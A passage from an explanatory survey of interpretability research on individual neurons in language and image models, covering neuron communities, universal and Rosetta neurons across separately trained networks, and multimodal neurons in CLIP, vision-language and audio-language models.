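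One community makes the model predict a word that begins with a vowel sound after "an". Its core is six neurons, each in a different layer. Shilov and colleagues tested them on 8,000 passages ending in "an" and measured the change in the model's prediction by KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. If the model was certain of one token, a divergence of 0.05 means that the token's probability fell to 95%, and a divergence of 5 means that it fell below 1%.

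| Neurons zeroed in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 |
| All except four that are nearly always influential | 3.15 |
| All except those four and the six community neurons | 0.053 |

The six neurons are therefore necessary, and together with the four general ones they can replace 86,016 neurons for this task. Removing only the six did more harm than removing nearly all the neurons, perhaps because the remaining ones then made words that don't fit "an" more likely.

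The six also show that ablating a neuron on its own can easily fail to reveal its role. Shilov and colleagues took 100 of the passages, kept only the community and the four general neurons in those layers, and removed community members in every combination. The neuron in layer 14 was by far the strongest. When it was the only member left, the average divergence was 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six were removed. Yet removing any single member, including the one in layer 14, had almost no effect while the other five stayed in place. The prediction was disrupted only when several were removed at once.

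Some communities lack such backup. Removing a single neuron from one that copies names from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Other communities choose between "is" and "are" after "there", close brackets or add numbers. One pair of neurons suppresses the word "fractions", and removing the pair raised the word's probability in one passage from 21% to 74%.

For 10.3% of new passages, Shilov and colleagues found a community of at most 128 neurons that was necessary and sufficient within at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. This figure covers only part of the model's computation for each passage, and it falls to 3.3% if a community has to account for at least 12 layers. The true share could be higher, because the method considers only the last token of each passage and can miss groups that work across several words. Still, the result is a reason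 not to generalise from the striking cases, since compact groups of neurons exist for many behaviours but this search found none for most passages.

### How much one neuron can do in each kind of model

| Network | Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, scenes | Zero one waterfall channel | Accuracy on waterfalls falls by 50 points |
| VGG-16, scenes | Zero 4 of 512 channels | Ski-resort accuracy falls from 81.4% to 64.0% |
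| BERT | Zero about four neurons | Probability of a fact falls by 29% of its value |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Scale one neuron | Answer changes from capital to state in most of 50 questions |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Zero six neurons | Median KL divergence of 4.99 after "an" |

In both kinds of model, one neuron or a handful can have a large effect on a narrow set of outputs. These effects can't be ranked by size, because the image studies measured accuracy over all the photographs in a class, while the language studies measured probabilities or answers on prompts researchers had chosen for the behaviour. The interventions also differed in scope, since zeroing a channel removes it everywhere in the picture, whereas Shilov and colleagues changed neurons at just one token.

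Two differences suggest that a single neuron matters less in a large language model than in an image model. First, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 channels, while each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons. Second, in AlexNet and VGG-16, all information about the photograph has to pass through each layer in turn, while in a transformer, the residual stream carries information past a layer even if its neurons are inactive. Given these differences, the effect of the neuron that flips capitals to states is impressive, but Arora and colleagues picked that neuron because it had the highest score in its group, so it is not typical.

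Pochinkov and colleagues applied the same procedure to text models and to a transformer that classifies images. With half of its attention coordinates set to zero, the image model kept 61% of its original accuracy, while the text models RoBERTa, OPT and Mistral kept 67%, 76% and 80%. The image model lost the most, but its result was closer to RoBERTa's than RoBERTa's was to Mistral's, and naming one of 1,000 kinds of object is a different task from predicting a token.

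## Whether separately trained networks learn the same neurons

Two networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data usually perform about equally well, but they may do so with different neurons. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four ways networks can be alike. They can give the same outputs, compute them by the same steps, represent the same information, or have individual parts that do the same job. A neuron is universal in this last sense if separately trained networks each have a neuron that activates on the same inputs.

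Networks can be alike in other ways without sharing neurons. Suppose one network has two neurons, one for feature p and one for an unrelated feature q, while a second network's two neurons compute p + q and p − q. Later layers of the second network can still recover p and q, so both networks can behave identically. Yet if p and q have equal variance, no neuron in one network correlates with a neuron in the other by more than 0.71. If each neuron in the second network mixed 100 such features evenly, its correlation with any single-feature neuron in the first would be at most 0.1.

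The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 12 in one network may correspond to neuron 340 in another. Researchers therefore run the same inputs through both networks and search for the pairs of neurons whose activations correlate most strongly.

### Four copies of one image network

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks on ImageNet with nearly the same design as AlexNet, changing only the random starting weights. All four had an accuracy of about 59%. The researchers then correlated each channel with every channel in the same layer of another copy, across all images and positions. This is the share of channels that had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5:

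| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counterpart | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

The best pairs of channels matched almost perfectly, but most channels in the later layers had no close counterpart, even though the networks had the same design, data and task.

Li and colleagues found that some correlations dropped sharply when they matched each channel to a different channel in the other network, instead of letting several channels share a match. They suggest that one network might use six channels to represent faces while another uses five, which would leave one channel without a good match.

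To look for such groups, they predicted each channel in one network from a weighted sum of channels in another, with an L1 penalty to limit the number of channels. The predictions used an average of 4.7 channels in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In these layers, small groups of channels in different networks often carry similar information but divide it up differently. In the last three layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. The researchers did not know why, so the networks may hold different information in those layers, or the method may have missed what they share.

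### Shared neurons in translation models

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) matched neurons across models to find important ones without labelled data. (The first author is Anthony Bau, not the David Bau of Network Dissection.) They trained 18 recurrent models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and three only copied English sentences. They ranked the 500 units in the top layer of each model's encoder by their highest correlation with any unit in the other models, ignoring the sign.

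In an English–Spanish translation model, zeroing the 10% of units with the closest counterparts in separately trained models lowered the translation score (BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100) by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the 10% with the weakest counterparts lowered it by only two or three. Many of the most closely matched units tracked position in the sentence, and position explained 92% of the variance in one such unit's activation. Position is a simple property that every translation model needs, so this ranking may favour simple neurons over equally important ones that are harder to match.

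The task also affected which neurons had counterparts. A neuron for verb tense in one English–Arabic model had correlations of 0.66 and 0.57 with units in the other two English–Arabic models. Its strongest correlation with a unit in any French model was −0.69, but it was only −0.33 in the copying models, which can copy a sentence without working out its tense.

Bau and colleagues then tried to control translations by changing activations. Setting a single neuron's activation changed the past tense to the present in 67% of cases, and in many others the translated word had no tense. Changing the present to the past worked 49% of the time. With five neurons, they could change singular and plural in at most 37% of cases and grammatical gender in 21%. But the team chose these neurons for how well their activations predicted the property in the translation, not for their correlation with other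 models. The experiment shows that some neurons can control tense, but doesn't test whether universal neurons give better control than others.

### Excess correlation in GPT-2

The best of 98,304 possible matches may have a fairly high correlation even if the two models have no particular neuron in common. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared five copies of medium-sized GPT-2, trained from different random seeds, and corrected for this with what they call excess correlation:

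1. Record all neurons' activations on 100 million tokens.
2. Find a neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models, and average the four values.
3. Mix the neurons of each layer in those models with a random matrix, which approximates a rotation, and repeat the search.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

Suppose a neuron's best matches have correlations of 0.75, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.69, which average 0.72, and its best matches after rotation average 0.15. Its excess correlation is 0.72 − 0.15 = 0.57, which is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the neuron counts as universal. Without the subtraction, a neuron could qualify just because it responds to something that almost any direction in the other models reflects.

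Only 1,253 neurons, or 1.3%, passed the cut-off, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled place to set it. A neuron's best match in another model was usually at a similar depth, and neurons with a good match in one model generally had good matches in the others too.

The universal neurons differed from others in the same layer. They tended to have large weights, a sign of usefulness in a model trained with weight decay. They also had strongly negative biases, so they rarely fired. Before the nonlinearity, their values were usually negative but occasionally very high, as expected of a neuron that detects a single rare feature. The values of other neurons roughly followed a bell curve. Many universal neurons had a recognizable role and fitted one of the neuron families found in GPT-2.

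Gurnee and colleagues consider the low percentage further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a model's behaviour. That conclusion goes beyond what they measured. If two models divide a topic among neurons differently, each neuron can have a clear meaning without a close counterpart in the other model. The 1.3% therefore isn't an estimate of how many neurons have a single meaning, and it doesn't contradict the 2026 claim that most neurons have one main function.

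A high correlation between neurons does not guarantee that they have a single meaning. Many universal neurons had near duplicates within the same model, but few of these had nearly identical weights. Gurnee and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that these neurons respond to the same common features but to different rare ones. Those differences would barely affect a correlation measured over ordinary text.

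In the smaller GPT-2, 4.16% of neurons were universal, or about 1,500 of about 37,000. Both the share and the number were higher than in the medium-sized model. Size alone can't explain the difference, since a Pythia model the same size as the smaller GPT-2 had just 1.26%.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five copies of the smaller model during training. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, the share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.71%. At a cut-off of 0.4 it rose from 9.58% to 11.33%, and at 0.6 from 2.00% to 2.41%, so the share depends much more on the cut-off than on this stretch of training. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were.

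Nandan and colleagues also found that zeroing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions much more than zeroing all the others. The universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. Universal neurons plausibly matter more than average, but removing the others, about 95% of the model's neurons, reportedly had minimal effect, which is surprising enough to need replication.

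### Rosetta neurons in image models

The GPT-2 experiments compared copies of one model. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) looked for matching neurons across eight image models with different designs and tasks. Five were recognition models, trained with labels, with captions or without either, and three were image generators. The title refers to the Rosetta Stone, which has the same text in three scripts.

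They used a generator to make 1,600 pictures and ran these through the recognition models. They compared units (channels or neurons) using maps of where each unit was active in each picture, resizing the maps when necessary. They kept a pair if each unit was among the other's five best matches. To find units common to several recognition models, they looked for units in those models that all matched the same generator unit, then grouped generator units that behaved alike.

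This typically left about 50 shared concepts. They included objects and parts, such as a head, a hand or a fish, and visual properties, such as outlines, shading or the colour red. Because the method needs no list of labels, it can find shared properties that Network Dissection would miss.

The matches were also good enough for editing pictures. The researchers adjusted a generator's input until its units were active in the same places as their counterparts in a recognition model processing a photograph. This let a generator that draws only cats draw one in the pose of a photographed dog.

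This is compatible with the many unmatched channels in the four copies of AlexNet. *Convergent Learning* measured what proportion of one network's channels had a close counterpart in another, while *Rosetta Neurons* searched for the best pairs and showed that some exist. Very different models can share about 50 concepts even if most of their units have no counterpart.

### One matching procedure for text and images

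*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) applied the same matching procedure to language and image models. All the models were transformers, and the neurons were hidden coordinates of their MLP layers. This avoids the usual problem of comparing MLP neurons in language models with convolutional channels in image models.

The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. For each comparison, the researchers matched two models of similar size from different families, using about 10 million tokens of text. The image recognition models came from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio families, with 80 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers matched each of these with an image generator of similar size, using 50,000 pictures that the generator had made.

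Two language models may split the same word differently. If one splits "returning" into "return" and "ing" and another into "re" and "turning", they share only the boundaries at the start and end of the word. Dravid and colleagues therefore averaged each neuron's activations over the whole word before comparing them. For images, they resized the activation maps to a common grid.

They then correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other and kept only mutual nearest neighbours, meaning pairs in which each neuron is the other's best match. Here is an invented case with two neurons in each model:

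| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A1 and B1 are each other's best match, so they count as Rosetta neurons. A2's best match is also B1, but B1 correlates more strongly with A1, so A2 is unmatched. B2's best match is A2, but A2's best match is B1, so B2 is unmatched too.

Unlike the excess correlation measure, this rule has no minimum correlation. A pair of neurons with a correlation of 0.3 can qualify, while a pair with a correlation of 0.9 may not if one of them has a near-duplicate in its own network. The counts of Rosetta neurons therefore can't be compared with the 1.3% for GPT-2.

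In both kinds of model, the number of Rosetta neurons R grew with the average number of neurons N in the two models approximately as

R = c × N^α,

where α was between about 0.5 and 0.7, and c differed between pairs of model families. At α = 0.6, ten times as many neurons give 10^0.6, or about four, times as many Rosetta neurons. If the smaller models have 100,000 neurons and 2,000 are Rosetta neurons, models with a million would have about 8,000. The number rises, but the share falls from 2% to 0.8%, which is 40% of what it was. At the ends of the range, the share would fall to 32% (α = 0.5) or 50% (α = 0.7).

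Several checks suggest that the growth isn't just a result of having more neurons to choose from. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number showed no consistent trend with size. When the researchers shuffled one trained model's activations so that they no longer lined up with the same inputs, only 20 to 100 matches remained. Counting two neurons as a match if each was among the other's several best matches increased the counts but hardly changed the exponents.

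The evidence for the exact form of the law is weaker. The curves fit the data very closely (R² of about 0.99), but each was fitted to only three to six points, and a curve with two adjustable numbers can easily fit three points. In the image experiments, the larger generators also came from different model families than the smaller ones, so size was not the only difference.

DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, was an exception because its number of Rosetta neurons didn't rise steadily with size. DINOv3's training includes a constraint that keeps its internal representations similar to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how the model distributes features among neurons, but they haven't tested the idea.

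Qwen2.5's gated neurons may cause another difficulty, because the sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary. The method matches neurons by their highest positive correlation, so if it used the full product of a neuron's two terms as the activation, it would miss counterparts that respond to the same thing with opposite signs.

The similar exponents are still the most direct evidence that neurons in language and image models change with size in a similar way, but they don't show that models of the same size have equally many shared neurons. Each language pair contains two models that predict text, whereas each image pair contains a generator and a recognition model. This difference probably matters more than the use of generated pictures. In a separate test on two recognition models, generated pictures gave about 93% as many matches as real photographs, and the two sets of matched neurons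 overlapped by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why the shared fraction might shrink

Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent with a mathematical model based on superposition. The model ranks features by importance, meaning how much they help reduce the network's error. The importance of the feature at rank r is proportional to 1/r^β, with β greater than 1, so it falls quickly down the ranking.

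Each feature has an isolation score s. Take the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly, and divide the variance that comes from the feature by the variance that comes from everything else. If the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance, s = 3. The network chooses the scores to maximize

Σ importance × log(1 + s),

while the sum of all the scores can't exceed a budget proportional to the number of neurons. The logarithm means that making an already clean feature cleaner brings less and less benefit. At the best allocation, a little more isolation would help every partly isolated feature equally, which gives

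s = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cut-off r₀, and zero for the rest. The cut-off grows roughly as N^(1/β). Here are the scores for β = 2 with a cut-off of 100, and with a cut-off of 200, which takes about four times as many neurons:

| Feature's rank | Isolation in the smaller network | Isolation in the larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 399 |
| 50 | 3 | 15 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

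Neurons that cleanly isolate the same feature in two models should match, because they share that feature and differ only in what else is mixed in. If a feature has a score of 3 in both models, the expected correlation is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If this is the minimum correlation for detecting a match, the smaller network has 50 matchable neurons and the larger one has 100. The larger network has four times as many neurons and twice as many matches, so the number of matches grows as the number of neurons to the power ½, which is 1/β.

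This explains why the count could grow more slowly than the network. It isn't strong evidence for superposition, though, because Dravid and colleagues didn't measure β independently, and any exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some β. Their simulations recovered the predicted exponents, but the simulated neurons followed the model's assumptions, so this mainly tests the matching procedure. Neurons could also fail to match without superposition, for example if they start with the same meaning in two models and then diverge.

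### Whether the shared neurons are more selective

The capacity model also predicts that Rosetta neurons should become more selective as models grow, while the remaining neurons should not. In the table, the feature at rank 10 becomes much cleaner in the larger network, but most features still have no neuron to themselves. This prediction is easier to test than the first. Dravid and colleagues found the predicted pattern in both kinds of model, but they measured selectivity in completely different ways.

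Each neuron in the language models was scored by the kurtosis of its vocabulary projection, minus 3 so that a bell curve scores 0. The score is high when the neuron mainly affects a few tokens. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average score rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for other neurons.

Image models have no equivalent vocabulary, so the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron, with maps of where the neuron was active, and asked it whether a single visual feature explained them all. The share of neurons that passed rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and fell for the others in OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the generators.

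The language measure is based on what a neuron adds to the output, and the image measure on what its strongest inputs have in common. For example, the "John" neuron in Llama promotes the same name on prompts about a password cracker and about a Gospel writer. It might score well on the language measure but seem unselective to a judge who looked only at the topics of those prompts. The results therefore support a similar trend in both kinds of model, but can't show which kind has more selective neurons.

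Each measure also has weaknesses. In GPT-2 and Pythia, prediction neurons with high kurtosis become more common in later layers, and the distribution of Rosetta neurons across layers varies with model size. Some of the rise in average kurtosis could therefore come from a change in which layers the Rosetta neurons are in. The image judge was given only strong activations, so it could miss a second meaning at weaker ones. In a test, it correctly distinguished a neuron's next five strongest images from five weakly activating ones 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to detect a trend across hundreds of neurons, but not to judge a single neuron reliably.

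Rosetta neurons in larger language models also responded to more specialized text. Dravid and colleagues took the 20 passages that activated each neuron most strongly and divided each text type's share of those passages by its share of the whole sample. If 24% of the passages were code and code made up 12% of the sample, the ratio would be 2. In Pythia and Qwen2.5, the ratios for code and mathematics rose with model size, while randomly chosen non-Rosetta neurons showed no similar trend. All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture and amount of text, so exposure to more code doesn't explain the trend in that family. The result fits the capacity model, in which larger networks can give less important features their own neurons.

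### Finding JavaScript with one neuron

Dravid and colleagues tested how selective a single Rosetta neuron can be. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, they chose a Rosetta neuron that seemed to respond to JavaScript, based on the passages of general text that activated it most strongly. They then ran it on functions in six programming languages, with JavaScript making up about 6% of the tokens. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had as many tokens as the actual JavaScript functions contained.

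They did the same with a non-Rosetta neuron from the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript. They then trained a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript code, where lower is better:

| Training data | F1 score for finding JavaScript | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
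| Chosen by the non-Rosetta neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Chosen by the Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| All the JavaScript | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall. Each selection had the same number of tokens as the true set, so a score of 0.98 means that about 98% of the selection was JavaScript and that it included about 98% of the JavaScript available. The non-Rosetta neuron was poor at finding JavaScript and often selected other web code, such as PHP, but its selection was still more useful for training than random functions.

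The Rosetta neuron's result is impressive because the neuron had to distinguish JavaScript from five other programming languages, not just from ordinary prose. It shows that a Rosetta neuron can be almost perfectly selective for a programming language. But the experiment compared only one neuron of each type, so it doesn't show that Rosetta neurons are usually this selective or that other neurons can't be.

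## Neurons that respond to both pictures and words

Dravid and colleagues compared language models with image models, but they never gave the same neuron both text and pictures. Some networks take both, so researchers can ask whether one neuron responds to a photograph of a horse and also to the word "horse". They call such a neuron multimodal, a modality being a type of input. The name covers three different situations:

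- An image network has a neuron that responds to a thing and to its written name. The name is part of the picture, as on a sign, so the network still receives only pixels.
- A language model receives images through an adapter, a small trained layer that turns an image encoder's output into vectors the language model can process. A neuron responds to the image and promotes a related word.
- A model trained on images and text together has a neuron that fires on both image tokens, which are vectors for parts of the picture, and text tokens.

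### Spider-Man in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied convolutional versions of CLIP's image encoder, in which each neuron is a channel. One neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the word "spider" in an image. By contrast, a person detector in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

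"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" compares these neurons in CLIP with cells in the human brain that a 2005 study found to respond to photographs of Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. The researchers avoid the term "concept neurons" because they think it might encourage people to read too much into the artificial ones. CLIP's neurons also fire weakly for associated things. For example, the Barack Obama neuron fires for Michelle Obama. The researchers therefore think of them as visual versions of the topic features found in language models.

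To find out what a neuron responds to, the researchers looked at synthesized images and at the photographs and images of printed English words that activated it most. They sorted neurons by hand into families such as people, emotions, regions, brands and holidays. In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, they judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable. The share of readable units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer was also 76%, but the procedures differed, and with only 50 neurons sampled, the true share in CLIP could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

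For a few neurons, the researchers also examined weaker activations. They collected about 650 images from across the activation range of a Donald Trump neuron and sorted them into categories without seeing the activations. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations related to Trump. Images that activated the neuron less strongly included colleagues such as Mike Pence, while pictures of Martin Luther King and rainbow flags made the activation negative. The content that activated an East Africa neuron changed more abruptly with activation strength. The neuron responded most strongly to flags and country names, but its much more common medium activations mostly reflected people's ethnicity, which the top examples alone would not have revealed.

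CLIP also has dozens of emotion neurons. The one for happiness responds to smiles and to words like "joy", and the one for surprise responds to "OMG!" and to shocked faces, even when something hides most of the face. English has more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, so the model combines neurons. Goh and colleagues calculated which image neurons contributed most to matching a picture with a text such as "I feel bored". For "bored" they were the neurons for relaxed and grumpy, and for "jealous" they were the neurons for success and grumpy. To check this, the researchers raised the top neuron's activation on a blank image, which improved the match with the emotion word. The researchers manually removed neurons that respond to word pairs, so these combinations are a little simpler than the ones in the model.

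### Misleading a classifier with a written label

If the same neurons respond to objects and to words, a written label might cause a classifier to misidentify the object in a photograph. Goh and colleagues tested this by printing a short text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Without the text, a classifier built on CLIP's image features was right 74.2% of the time.

| Text added | Intended wrong answer | Success rate | Pixels changed |
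|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% | 7.6% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% | 8.3% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% | 8.4% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% | 7.0% |

They found "shark" by trying the names of ImageNet classes, but found the other three by looking for neurons that were sensitive to text. The piggy-bank neuron, for example, also responds to "price" and "cheap". The neurons' responses therefore helped to predict the whole system's mistakes, which is better evidence that the neurons matter than a set of matching examples. Switching off the piggy-bank neuron and repeating the attack would test its role more directly, since other neurons may carry the same information. Gandelsman and colleagues' later work on second-order effects gave a more systematic way to find such misleading overlaps in CLIP.

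### Giving pictures to a model that learned only from text

CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, which encourages its image encoder to learn about words. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a system whose image encoder and language model were trained separately. BEIT, an image encoder trained without text, processed the pictures, and GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, wrote the captions. Only a linear adapter between them was trained on captioned images. GPT-J's weights stayed fixed, so its MLP neurons had learned only from text.

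The researchers searched for the neurons that turned image content into words in three steps:

1. Cut the picture into 196 patches, pass them through BEIT and the adapter, and have GPT-J continue the phrase "A picture of".
2. Take the first noun in the caption. For each neuron and patch, multiply the neuron's value by the slope of the noun's score with respect to that value, which gives roughly how much the score would fall without the neuron.
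3. Compare the output vectors of the highest-scoring neurons with the vocabulary, and list the ten tokens that each neuron promotes most.

One neuron in layer 14 was active on pictures of horses and promoted "horses", "racing" and "ponies". About half of the 100 top neurons for a picture promoted mostly real words, while others promoted fragments such as "onds" and "rog". Even the neurons that promoted real words did not always match the picture closely. The top neurons for a single picture included some for birds, aircraft and boats.

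On a standard measure of how well text fits an image, the readable neurons' words scored 23.4, compared with 21.7 when the researchers paired them with the wrong pictures. GPT-J's captions scored 23.6, but this comparison favors the neurons because the researchers counted only the best-scoring neuron for each picture.

Ablation gave clearer results. Removing the 6,400 top neurons, about 1.4% of the model's total, lowered the noun's probability by 80% on average, while removing 6,400 random neurons from the same layers made little difference. The captions also changed as Schwettmann and colleagues removed more neurons. "A man surfing on a wave" became "a man in a kayak on a lake" after 50 neurons, and "a dog with a cat" became "a lion and a zebra" after 100. One caption about a cake stayed the same until they removed 800. The first changes often kept part of the original scene, so a small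 group of neurons seems to hold some of the content while others hold the rest.

### Where image content becomes language

Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that GPT-J, rather than the adapter, translates image patches into something like words. They found the five tokens nearest to each vector that the adapter produced. These tokens fitted the picture no better than tokens near random vectors did (19.17 and 19.22 on the same measure), while nouns from human captions scored 27.89. Their other evidence was that most of the high-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28.

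This is good evidence that the adapter's output isn't yet a list of words. GPT-J still gets information from that output, since it could not caption the pictures otherwise. The adapter may use directions that match no single token but still activate the right neurons. Schwettmann and colleagues say they know little about how these vectors are organised.

*Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2023) located multimodal neurons much deeper than the earlier study had, mostly in the higher layers of two vision-language models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. But the two studies scored neurons differently. The later score multiplied a neuron's activation just before the model wrote the noun by the direct effect of the neuron's output vector on that noun. The earlier score used activations at the image patches and allowed for effects through later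 layers. The results could both be right if early neurons convert the content of a patch into something word-like and late neurons write the word. The studies also used different models, so we can't tell from the layer numbers alone where the conversion happens.

Pan and colleagues tested the neurons they found by editing the output weights to turn "bird" into "cat". In LLaVA, the edit also worked on a second picture of a bird and left the caption of a waterfall unchanged. The neurons also promoted more fitting words than those found with the earlier method, but this is partly because the score favours neurons whose output vectors point towards the noun.

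Both studies chose neurons for their effect on a word the model was about to write, which is different from firing when that word appears in the input. A neuron that helps the model write "horse" when shown a picture of a horse might not respond to a sentence about horses.

### Neurons that fire on image and text tokens

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, measured how neurons respond to image and text tokens. They ran LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL 2.5 on 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions and kept the 50 examples that most activated each MLP neuron. After rescaling activations from 0 to 10, they counted an example as visual if more than four image tokens exceeded 2, and as textual if more than two text tokens exceeded 3. An example could be both or neither. If 45 of a neuron's 50 examples were both, they gave the neuron a 90% probability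 of being multimodal.

| Neurons with a probability above 80% | LLaVA 1.5 | InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Neither | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| No clear type | 69.2% | 69.5% |

Most neurons don't clearly belong to any category, and the share in each category would change with the thresholds. Xu and colleagues also counted about 10,000 of the clearest neurons in each category by layer. In both models, visual and text neurons were common in the early and middle layers and rare in the late ones, while multimodal neurons were more common in the late layers.

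They used GPT-4o to describe what activated each neuron, giving it pictures in which the more active patches were more transparent. To score a description, they used it to predict the neuron's activations and correlated the predictions with the real activations, as OpenAI had done for text. GPT-4o made the predictions for text tokens. It was poor at locating objects, so for pictures they used Grounded SAM 2, a model that outlines the objects described in a phrase, and predicted 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. A multimodal neuron's score was the average of its scores for pictures and text.

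In LLaVA, the average score was 0.160 for visual neurons, 0.240 for text neurons and 0.235 for multimodal neurons. The lower visual score doesn't show that visual neurons are harder to describe, because the two simulators work differently. The image simulator produces an outline, which can't represent degrees of activation. If a lamp covers two of four patches and the real activations are 10, 2, 0 and 0, a perfect outline predicts 1, 1, 0 and 0, and its correlation with the real activations is only 0.73.

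### One concept or two coincident responses

A multimodal neuron usually responded to the same subject, such as doughnuts or aeroplanes, in both the picture and the text. But each text described the picture that came before it, so attention could have carried information from the image to the words. A neuron that fires on "doughnuts" in such a description may be responding to the picture again. To rule this out, researchers have to present the picture and the text separately.

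Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, did so for facts about people and objects. They asked InstructBLIP about something using its name alone, a picture with a phrase such as "the object in the image", or a picture with the name. They then ranked neurons by their contribution to the answer, using the same kind of score as Pan and colleagues. The top 50 neurons for the name alone and the top 50 for the picture alone had an overlap of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model had both the picture and the name, the top 50 were almost the same as for the picture alone (0.930). When they used existing methods to edit a fact with a picture present, the model often still gave the old answer to a text-only question.

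This is strong evidence against assuming that a model stores each fact once for both pictures and words. It is weaker evidence that no neurons are shared, because a neuron can respond to both inputs without being among the top contributors to both answers. The high overlap between the two conditions with pictures may also reflect how the model processes any picture. Comparing different objects would show how much of the overlap is specific to the object.

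The most complete test so far used sound instead of pictures. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran three models on recordings, such as an angry voice, and separately on sentences such as "The speaker feels angry". For each label, they ranked neurons by how much their activation exceeded their average on the other labels, and kept the top neurons for sound and for text. They then checked whether the sound and text neurons overlapped more when the labels matched than when they differed. If angry voices shared 20 neurons with "angry" but also 18 with "happy", most of the overlap would not be specific to anger. Matching labels shared significantly more neurons in all nine combinations of model and task where the researchers could test this. They also found largely the same neurons when they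 replaced "angry" with synonyms such as "furious".

Lin and colleagues also used the text to change what the models recognised in sound. They calculated how the shared neurons' activations differed between sentences about happiness and sentences about another emotion, then added a multiple of that difference while the model processed a recording. With a large enough multiple, Qwen2.5-Omni answered "happy" for every silent recording, compared with 20% without steering and at most 45% when random neurons were steered. Across all labels, steering the shared neurons worked better than steering random ones in 35 of 48 cases in two of the models, but in only seven of 24 in the third. Setting the shared neurons to zero usually harmed the matching task before the others. In Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion recognition declined after 1,618 neurons were set to zero, while the other tasks did not decline until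 about 72,000 were.

Changes derived from text also affect recognition from sound, which is hard to explain if the neurons just happen to respond to both. But the interventions changed whole groups of neurons, so they don't show that any one neuron has a single meaning. Some may respond to both angry voices and the word "angry" while also doing something unrelated.

Goh and colleagues found a neuron in CLIP that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another that responds to actors and velociraptors. They call these neurons "conjoined" because the concepts overlap superficially, here in spelling, and then extend in different directions. They suggest that such a neuron might be left over from a time in training when the network couldn't tell the words apart, though they haven't ruled out chance. This explanation resembles the recursive generalization that Cammarata,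 who worked on the CLIP study, proposed in 2026. A simple test using photographs of Philadelphia and its written name could miss the Philadelphia neuron's other concepts.

A stricter test of a supposed horse neuron would include "stallion" and "mare", which are related to "horse" in meaning, and "house" and "hoarse", which look or sound like it. It would also sample inputs that activate the neuron weakly and check, as with the cat and car neuron, whether the picture and the word activate it through a shared cause or separate ones.
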